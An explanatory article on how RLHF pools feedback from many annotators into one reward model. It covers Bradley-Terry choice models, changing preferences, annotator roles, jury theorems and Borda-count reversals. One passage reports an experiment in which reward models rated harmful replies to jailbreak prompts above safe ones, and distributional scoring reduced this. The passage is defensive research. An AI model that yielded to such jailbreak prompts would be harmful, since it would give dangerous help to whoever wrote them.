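# Pooling feedback from many people to learn a reward model, and the assumption that their preferences change in the same way

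## What pooling feedback from many annotators assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can say which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers collect many such judgements and fit a reward model to them, which is a function that scores behaviour by how much people are likely to prefer it. They then train the system towards behaviour that scores well. An annotator is anyone whose judgements are used to fit the reward model, whether a paid contractor or a user who clicks on the better of two replies.

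There is usually only one reward model, though feedback usually comes from many annotators. Pooling means fitting a single model to everyone's feedback without regard to who gave which judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of handling annotators who disagree: a separate model for each person, or one model of the group's mean preference. It reports that the group model is more common.

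OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022) on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). InstructGPT's training became the template, though later recipes have many more stages. For mathematics, an automatic check of the answer can now replace a learned score, but reward models are still used for qualities that no automatic check covers.

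### From comparisons to a single score

The usual link between a score and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For an annotator who compares behaviours A and B, it gives

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward function, and σ turns a difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how closely the choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the annotator always picks the best option (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). If A scores one point more than B, the annotator chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

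Kaufmann and colleagues explain the formula by supposing that the annotator perceives each option's value with a random error and picks whichever looks best at that moment. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the result is exactly Bradley-Terry (with β = 1). The model therefore includes choice noise, meaning that one person's answers to the same question can vary while their preferences stay the same. It also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in score grows, which is hard to believe of real people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and much-cited application to neural networks, therefore added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, whatever the gap.

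To fit r, developers look for the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Write Aᵢ for the behaviour that won comparison i and Bᵢ for the one that lost. With β fixed at 1, the standard objective, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, present it, amounts to choosing r to maximise

Σᵢ log σ(r(Aᵢ) − r(Bᵢ)).

The index i counts comparisons, and nothing in the expression refers to a person. Had the developers kept the annotators apart, with j for the person, they would have written

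Σⱼ Σᵢ log σ(βⱼ(rⱼ(Aⱼᵢ) − rⱼ(Bⱼᵢ))).

Pooling sets every rⱼ equal to one r and every βⱼ equal to one β. The index j then has no effect, and *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) notes that the standard pooled objective drops it. Suppose Ana chooses A over B ten times and Ben chooses B over A ten times. Under the pooled model, their choices have the same likelihood as those of one person who cannot tell A from B and picks each ten times. In both cases, the best-fitting r scores A and B equally.

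Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the comparisons, a technique known as direct preference optimization. It uses the same logistic likelihood, with the system's own output probabilities in place of r, so it pools feedback in the same way if the data don't identify the annotators.

### Why developers pool anyway

Each person gives very little feedback. PRISM is a public dataset of conversations with language models that keeps a stable identifier for every participant. Raj drew 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 of its participants, or about 19 each. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of these features, so 19 either-or answers are too few to determine their weights.

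Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice as a trade between two errors. A model fitted to one person's data has high variance: a few different answers would have produced a very different model. A model fitted to everyone's data is steadier, but it is biased for anyone who differs from the crowd. (Partial pooling, which blends the two, is a middle course.)

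Pooling also allows predictions for people who have given no feedback. Raj trained a reward model on feedback from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. It picked the preferred response in 64% of their comparisons, where guessing would get 50%, so some of what it learned from one group applies to another. The errors in the other 36% could come from differences in what people want, careless answers or a weak model, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which.

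Sometimes researchers have to pool feedback because the dataset doesn't let them compare annotators. HelpSteer2, a widely used set of ratings, is released without annotator identities (*Whose Gold?*, 2026). PRISM includes identities but assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref is one of the few exceptions, with four annotators on each of its 10,461 comparisons.

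### When the annotators change

Everything so far treats r as fixed. RLHF for language models usually treats each prompt as a separate, one-step episode, so it can't represent a person's preferences changing over time or the AI system causing that change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply the missing part. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process is the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

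- S is the set of states of the world outside the person, such as the conversation so far.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ is everything in a person at a given time that affects how they evaluate behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action. The part of T that concerns θ is the person's preference dynamics.
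- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. It scores the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ by way of action aₜ, and there is one such function for every θ.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. A nudge moves her from θ = tired to θ = energised; without one, she is tired at the next step. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her score for each action changes sign with her state, and the trainer's action determines her state at the next step.

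Carroll and colleagues leave open whether being tired changes a person's preferences. They informally define R_θ as whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if someone ran it on the person in state θ. Hunger, a false belief or a passing mood therefore counts as part of θ as long as the method cannot separate it from preference. This definition is broad, but it fits the data developers have, because a comparison made by a tired person looks like any other in the dataset.

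### The two assumptions

Using this model for a real person requires knowing T and the value of R_θ for every state the person might reach. In most applications, it is infeasible to watch one person long enough to see all of that. But other people are in those states today, and Appendix A.6 of the same paper proposes learning from them on two conditions.

The shared-reward assumption is that people in the same cognitive state evaluate behaviour in the same way. Different people must be able to share a cognitive state θ, at least in the respects that affect their reward functions, and Algorithm 1 in the appendix then fits one reward function to everyone in that state. The shared-dynamics assumption is that everyone's cognitive state changes by the same rule, T. Carroll and colleagues present both as conditions under which the learning should be possible, but do not argue in the appendix that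 either is true.

Each can hold without the other. Suppose a second person, Omar, uses the same trainer, and nudges now work only some of the time.

| | Shared dynamics holds | Shared dynamics fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared reward holds** | Both dislike nudges when tired and like them when energised. A nudge energises either of them 80% of the time. | Both score nudges alike in each state. A nudge energises Diana 80% of the time and Omar 10%. |
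| **Shared reward fails** | A nudge energises either of them 80% of the time. Omar dislikes nudges even when energised. | Omar dislikes nudges in both states, and a nudge energises him only 10% of the time. |

In the top right cell, a developer could pool Diana's and Omar's judgements state by state and get the correct reward functions. But if the developer pooled their histories in equal parts, they would conclude that a nudge works 45% of the time, which is wrong about both Diana and Omar. In the bottom left cell, the pooled rule of change is correct, but the pooled reward function for the energised state is wrong.

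The shared-reward assumption is stronger when θ describes a person's state more coarsely. If θ contains everything that affects a person's evaluation, two people who score the same behaviour differently are in different states by definition, so the assumption cannot fail. But then there may be no two people in the same state, and so no feedback to pool. In practice, θ will be a description that somebody chose or a model inferred, such as "tired", and two people who both fit the description may still disagree.

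The definition of θ supports the shared-dynamics assumption less. θ covers what affects evaluation, and whatever makes a person easy or hard to sway need not affect how they score anything today. Adding that to θ, along with every other lasting trait, would make both assumptions true, but as before, fewer people would match the more detailed description.

### Four ways annotators can differ

Lasting differences between annotators are called heterogeneity. Annotators can differ in their reward function, their choice noise, or the rule by which their preferences change. They can also differ temporarily, because they are in different states when they answer. The table compares these four differences with three assumptions a developer might make: ordinary pooling with one fixed r and one β, shared reward, and shared dynamics.

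| What differs | Example | Ordinary pooling | Shared reward | Shared dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function (R_θ at the same θ) | Omar dislikes nudges even when energised | Rules it out | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Choice noise (β) | Omar answers without reading | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it |
| Present state (θ) | Diana answers tired, Omar after a run | Rules it out if it affects the answer | Allows it | Allows it |
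| Rule of change (T) | Nudges rarely energise Omar | Leaves no room for change | Allows it | Rules it out |

Ordinary pooling makes by far the strongest assumption of the three about people's current preferences. It treats Diana's judgements on the couch and after a workout as samples of the same preferences. The shared-reward assumption allows people to be in different states, but it requires a record or good estimate of the state, θ, for every judgement.

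Carroll and colleagues' two assumptions don't cover choice noise, so a developer who fits one β to everyone in a given state is making a third assumption, usually without saying so. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that β is typically fixed across annotators and comparisons, which amounts to assuming that everyone is equally reliable all the time. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry with several models that relax this assumption, including one that gives each annotator their own precision but keeps a single set of scores.

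In those models, β and r enter the formula only as a product, so a person with strong preferences who answers inconsistently can look exactly like a person with mild preferences who answers consistently. With a reward gap of two points at β = 1 or one point at β = 2, a person picks the better option 88% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues report that β cannot be recovered without a calibration reward, a reward function known from some other source. A pooled model that ranks annotators by reliability relies on the assumption that they all share the same r.

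No value of β can also account for errors that many people share. Horter and colleagues point out that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as random, whereas cognitive biases push many people in the same direction. Adding annotators averages out random errors but leaves the shared bias in r.

Agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish these differences. Kaufmann and colleagues report that annotators in the InstructGPT work agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all questions were equally hard, people with identical preferences who each picked the better answer 84% of the time would agree about that often (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The rate would be the same if 84% of people always wanted one thing and 16% always wanted the other, or if everyone shared a single reward function per state and 16% happened to be tired. A difference in the rule by which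 preferences change is even harder to detect, because it does not affect judgements collected at one moment. Detecting it requires data from the same people over time.

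## What disagreement between annotators can mean, and when pooling is right

Whether disagreement between annotators is a sign of error depends on what they were asked to do. If a company asks twenty contractors to apply its style guide and they split twelve to eight, some of them have misread the guide. If it asks twenty members of the public whether a chatbot should take sides on political questions and they also split twelve to eight, perhaps nobody has made a mistake, but a reward model fitted to the pooled answers treats both splits the same way.

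### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators make the judgments that the system's designers would make themselves if they had time. Under *evidence*, annotators' answers inform the designers about the world, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Under *authority*, annotators settle the matter because of who they are, as a legislature does, so the designers have a reason to comply even if they think the annotators chose badly.

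InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they favored annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Also in 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets this as an example of evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a method that models each annotator separately and requires the developer to choose whose votes count and in what proportion.

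The role determines whether pooling is the right operation:

| Role | Is pooling right? | What disagreement signifies |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Yes, because there is one target, the designers' judgement | Somebody misread the designers, who can overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes, if people are usually right and err independently | At least one person is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | Only if the annotators represent the community and the model keeps the proportions | The community is divided |
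| Authority | Only if pooling amounts to a voting rule that the developer can defend | People want different things, and a fair procedure has to settle it |

Disagreement between annotators can be evidence about a community. Suppose 70% of its members prefer answer A to answer B. A pooled Bradley-Terry model can represent this split as a score gap of 0.85, since σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70. If the developer first replaces each person's choice with the majority's, the minority's preferences are lost from the data, so Coyne recommends training on proportions. But a system that simply maximises the score will still produce A every time, whatever the size of the gap.

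Authority is harder to establish than the other roles, because being hired as an annotator doesn't give anyone authority over the public. Coyne suggests that a group of annotators could have this authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed, at least implicitly, to accept their decisions. A developer who screens annotators for agreement with the designers therefore cannot also claim that they speak for the public. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in jury trials, where people accept verdicts both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

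Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and one might have applied company policy where another applied a personal view. They would then disagree because they were answering different questions. Coyne suggests this partly explains the low agreement rates in the literature. He offers no measurements, but calls for experiments on how instructions affect answers.

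Some answers may not reflect a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers people give only because the task requires an answer. Disagreement among answers of the last kind is not evidence of what anyone wants.

### When a majority is better than its members

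The best case for pooling is evidence about a fact. Suppose five annotators judge whether a dosage is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

So the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with 25 such annotators it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The theorem assumes that voters share a common target, make independent errors, and are each right more than half the time.

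Even experts may not share a common target, meaning one answer that is correct for everybody. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) describes the disagreement among its experts as "framework-based and normative", meaning that they judged by different standards. More experts, or more careful ones, would not bring such a group closer to a single correct answer. The same paper cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. That pattern is hard to explain as random error, though it could come from differences in either values or knowledge.

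Annotators who never meet can still make correlated errors, because they may read the same misleading source or follow the same ambiguous instruction. Suppose that one question in five contains a convincing falsehood, and that each annotator is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of five annotators is right 78.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if their errors were independent. Adding annotators raises the majority's accuracy to just under 81% at about 13 people, after which it falls towards 80% because a large group gets nearly all of the misleading questions wrong.

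Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a theorem with weaker premises, under which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. The example only roughly matches this result, because a crowd of thousands does better than one person or five but slightly worse than 13.

Ensuring that annotators are right more than half the time is also harder than it looks. If each of five annotators is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so pooling lowers accuracy. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, so people do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a fluent but false answer. Average accuracy can hide this problem. In the example above, errors are independent once the questions are sorted into ordinary and misleading ones, but accuracy on the misleading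 ones is 30%. According to the encyclopedia entry, this tension is general, because sorting questions more finely to make errors independent also makes one more likely to find a group of questions that people usually get wrong.

### A shared goal and unequal reliability

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the first annotator's answers. Reward learning can allow for such differences by fitting one r for everybody but a separate β for each annotator. This model can treat an answer that contradicts the others as a mistake if the annotator has a low β, but the fitted scores have to account for it if the annotator has a high β.

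*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that collecting answers only from the annotators with the highest β can be a mistake. An annotator who never errs picks A whether it is slightly better than B or far better. An annotator with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if it is better by half a point and 88% of the time if it is better by two points, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. In the paper's simulation, 21 annotators with β between 0 and 4 compared restaurants. Choosing the most informative annotator for each question gave more accurate rewards than always choosing the most reliable. The best choice was usually a high-β annotator early on, to find out which restaurant was better, and a lower-β one later, to find out by how much.

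However, most of the less reliable annotators in this simulation were still accurate. The weights on the restaurants' features ranged from −10 to 10, and two of the features ranged from 1 to 10, so the scores of two restaurants typically differed by about 30 points. With that difference, even an annotator with β = 0.2 picks the better restaurant more than 99% of the time. The result therefore doesn't justify keeping people who click at random (β = 0), because their answers carry no information about r. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the developer knows every β in advance and that everyone shares one reward function.

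Developers have to estimate how reliable annotators are, which they can do by including some questions with known answers or by comparing annotators with one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach. Its method alternates between inferring the true preferences behind conflicting answers and updating its estimates of each annotator's reliability. The paper explicitly assumes that a true preference exists. If none exists, the method will still return reliability estimates, and an annotator who consistently wants something different may look unreliable.

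A single β per person is also crude, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Newer models let β vary with the type of prompt, or predict it from information about the annotator, such as demographic background. Predicting β from such information needs particular care, because a model with one r can represent a demographic group's different preferences only as lower reliability.

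### Weighting people without knowing the truth

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement. Everyone answers the same questions, with +1 for A and −1 for B, and the developer computes the covariance between each pair of annotators, a measure of how far their answers move together. If errors are independent and A is right as often as B, two annotators who are right with probabilities p and q have a covariance of

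(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

For accuracies of 90% and 80% this is 0.48, and for 90% and 50% it is zero. Reliable annotators therefore tend to agree with one another, while those who guess agree with others only as often as chance predicts. The Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from 2014, uses this pattern to weight each annotator's vote, so the developer doesn't need to know any of the correct answers. It takes the weights from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the set of weights that best summarises the pattern. But agreement alone can't show which side is right, so Chhan and colleagues assume that a majority of annotators judge by the same reward function.

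Chhan and colleagues' 2024 experiments used simulated annotators who judged the movements of simulated robots. The annotators' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in people. For a walking robot, they drew 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 annotators). The weighted vote had a lower error rate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points, and it helped most when the annotators' reliability varied most.

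They then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. For one crowd, the weighted vote's error rate was about four points lower, and the robots trained on its labels earned more reward in all three tasks. For the other, the two kinds of vote had similar error rates, and weighting helped little. The weighting takes little computation, but it matters only if some annotators are much better than others.

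The same weights can reveal a minority with a different goal. In another simulation, 11 annotators wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the robot could not yet do both well, and the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of a line near zero. After 100,000 steps, it had learned to do both, so the groups agreed about which attempts were better and their weights no longer differed. With 150 annotators, split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering method also found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. At 25,000 steps, a separate weighted vote within each group recovered the minority's preferences with about 1% error and the majority's with none.

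So a developer who finds no minority may only have asked questions on which both goals favour the same answer. A developer who does find one still has to decide how to treat its answers. With a negative weight, the vote counts a person's choice of A as evidence for B, which is sensible if the person has confused the buttons but wrong if they want a high jump. To tell which is the case, the developer has to look at what the group chose.

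The method also requires every annotator to answer every question. PRISM does not meet this requirement because each conversation has only one participant, and Chhan and colleagues' simulations and theory do not cover feedback this sparse.

### A shared goal and different beliefs

People who want the same thing can also disagree because they expect different consequences. Two chess players who care only about winning may disagree about whether to sacrifice a queen. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ, so in their terms the players are in different cognitive states, and the developer would fit a separate reward function for each. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to recover the goal they share.

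Their model covers choices between short stretches of behaviour, each a sequence of states and actions that ends in some state s_T. The annotator scores a stretch by its bootstrapped return,

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T).

The sum is the reward during the stretch, and V(s_T) is the annotator's estimate of the reward to come, which may be wrong. The probability of a choice is σ applied to the difference between two such scores. The developer estimates r and V together and then trains the system on r alone.

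Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step subtracts one point from its score. Two annotators both want it to reach the treasure quickly, but they have different beliefs about the grid's left wall. Path A takes one step and ends at that wall. Path B takes two steps and ends nearer the treasure. The annotator who thinks the wall is solid might value the end of A at 2 and the end of B at 8, for totals of 1 and 6, and so choose B. The annotator who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right might value the ends at 9 and 8, for totals of 8 and 6, and so choose A.

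Marklund and Van Roy simulated two such people on a five-by-five grid. Both gave a reward of 1 for the top right corner and 0 for everywhere else, but only one believed that the robot could pass through walls. Fitting each person's choices separately led to the same reward function. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that the reward function can be recovered in general under two conditions. Some reward function must represent the person's long-run preferences, and the person must judge each stretch by imagining how events would continue from its end, with no lasting effect from where they started.

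Too little data is a serious obstacle. The grid has only 25 states, while Raj's PRISM data had about 19 comparisons per participant. Learning is faster when both stretches end in the same state, because V(s_T) then cancels. Such comparisons are also easier to pool, because two equally consistent people with the same r will choose with the same probabilities, whatever they believe about the future. For other comparisons, a developer could share r between people and fit a separate V for each, but Marklund and Van Roy did not test this. Using comparisons that end in the same state suits robots better than chatbots, since two different replies rarely leave a conversation in the same state.

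The method can also fail if people don't choose in the way it assumes, for instance, if they judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. If they do so with false beliefs about the environment, the model can represent those beliefs as goals. The experiments used simulated people whose beliefs never changed and who could see everything that affected the reward.

### Deciding whether to pool

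Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge, because different standards apply to correctness, tone and offensiveness. The developer can then decide about each one as follows.

1. Ask what would make an answer correct. If the designers' own wishes settle it, as they often do for tone, pool the feedback and check it against labels from the designers.
2. If a fact settles it, test annotators on questions with known answers, including misleading ones. Pool if they are right more than half the time on each kind of question. If several people have answered the same questions and their reliability varies widely, weight them.
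3. If annotators share a goal but expect different consequences, collect comparisons with the same ending where possible, or model their beliefs separately.
4. If a community's views settle it, sample that community and keep the proportions. Don't remove people for disagreeing with the majority.
5. If no fact or shared standard settles it, decide whether the designers or the public should have the final say. If it is the public, choose a voting rule before fitting a reward model.
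6. If annotators in steps 1 to 3 turn out to have different goals, stop treating their disagreement as error, because a single pooled score may then represent none of them.

Separate reward models still have to be combined when, for example, honesty and politeness conflict. Coyne does not specify the weights, but points out that choosing them raises the same question of whether annotators should extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority.

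## What a pooled reward model learns when annotators want different things

Suppose nobody's preferences change over time and everyone answers with the same reliability, β = 1, but people want different things. Pooling still produces one score for each behaviour. That score depends on how often people choose each behaviour, so it can rank behaviours differently than the average of what people want would.

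### The pooled model matches choice frequencies

Take one pair, A and B. Developers collect n comparisons, each from a person drawn at random, and A wins a fraction p of them. Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The pooled log-likelihood is

n[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))].

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). The derivative of the whole expression is therefore n[p(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − p)σ(d)], which simplifies to n[p − σ(d)]. It is zero when σ(d) = p, so at the best-fitting gap, the predicted probability of choosing A equals the observed share of choices for A.

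Now suppose that group j makes up a fraction wⱼ of the population and prefers A by dⱼ, a negative number if the group prefers B. Its members choose A with probability σ(dⱼ), so with plenty of data the fitted gap satisfies

σ(d) = Σⱼ wⱼσ(dⱼ).

The average reward gap is Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ. It would always agree with the gap the pooled model learns if σ were a straight line, but σ is an S-shaped curve. In the following example, the two gaps have opposite signs.

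| | Share of people | Reward gap, A minus B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second group | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | −0.4 | 53.6% |

To predict that A is preferred 53.6% of the time, the pooled model has to score A higher than B by log(0.536/0.464) ≈ 0.14, even though B's average reward is higher by 0.4. More data won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 53.6% more precise.

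The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens out when preferences are strong. Members of the second group would choose A 50% of the time if they were indifferent, 12% if they preferred B by 2 units, and 2% if they preferred it by 4 units. Even stronger preferences would barely lower that share further. However much the second group dislikes A, the overall share for A can't fall below 0.6 × 0.881 = 52.8%, so the pooled model will score A at least 0.11 higher than B.

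The result also depends on how reliably people answer. With the same rewards but β = 0.5, people would choose A only 48.6% of the time, and the pooled model would favour B.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer minority badly needs the information. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard, since it would be dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences.

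### Several options and the Borda count

With more than two options, one set of scores has to account for many pairs at once, and it may not match the choice share in each. Write p(a, c) for the share of people who choose a over c. If every pair comes up equally often, setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives, for every option a,

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c),

where c runs over the other options. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a in one round against every other option, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Since σ is increasing, an option with a higher score has more predicted wins. The scores must therefore rank the options by their actual wins.

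Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating another option. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. It also allows for a small penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees a unique solution. The theorem covers disagreement caused by any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's mood or instructions, so the disagreement need not come from different people.

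The Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third, and everyone always chooses by their ranking. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2 wins. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4. The pooled model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to either alternative. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, which implies that people choose B over A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

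If the developers had never included C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. The majority, which prefers A, could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's total to 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The pooled ranking also depends on which options the developers happen to sample. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses:

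| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the pooled ranking puts response 2 first. At 4%, it puts response 1 first, even though the average rewards are the same. Response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does, so it gains more when response 3 appears more often.

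Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136 (9%). These results are simulated, but they are based on real disagreements among survey respondents.

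### Scoring with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting hidden context with *distributional preference learning*, in which the model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. The developers fit the distributions so that a score drawn for the winning response tends to be higher than one drawn for the losing response. A response that pleases some people and annoys others should get a wide distribution.

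They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured r², the share of variation in the scores that the responses themselves explain, which falls when hidden context matters more. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

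The wide distributions were useful for spotting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts. When the researchers instead ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution, a very low score, the version with fixed scores ranked the harmful response higher for 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The hidden context was the labelling instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method finds disagreements between people given the same instruction.

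The method doesn't recover average rewards either. In the 60/40 example, the normal version must give A a higher mean score than B to predict that people choose A 53.6% of the time.

### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

Suppose that in a second population everyone prefers A to B by 0.14. They also choose A 53.6% of the time. If each person answers once and anonymously, the data from the two populations look the same, so no method of analysis can tell them apart, even though average reward favours B in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the option they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry.

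Developers can tell the two populations apart if they ask each person twice. In the first, 46.6% of people would choose A both times, because most people who choose A once belong to the group that likes it. In the second, only 28.7% (0.536²) would. This assumes that people answer afresh the second time instead of repeating an answer they remember.

Other kinds of data might also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for comparisons of three responses instead of two. Response times might help too, since people usually decide quickly when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of an anonymous group. The proof uses the drift-diffusion model, in which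 a person accumulates evidence and answers once it reaches a threshold. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it doesn't cover a population in which some people are more cautious than others.

Some experimental evidence suggests that response times carry this information. In a perceptual task described in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people took 2.2 seconds on average when two items were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference. But the task had correct answers, and reading time could hide the effect when people compare chatbot replies.

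### Average reward as a target

Shirali and colleagues argue for using average reward as the target when one system has to serve everybody, although it is not obviously the right choice. They require a rule that ranks responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 3 to all of one person's rewards does not change that person's choices.

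This rules out, for example, ranking options by the reward of whoever likes them least. Suppose Ana's rewards are 3 for A and 1 for B, and Ben's are 2 for A and 4 for B. The lowest reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. If we add 3 to both of Ana's rewards, the lowest reward is 2 for A and 4 for B, so B wins, even though neither person would choose differently. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards (plus a constant) pass the test. They then weight everyone equally, since unequal weights would need a special justification.

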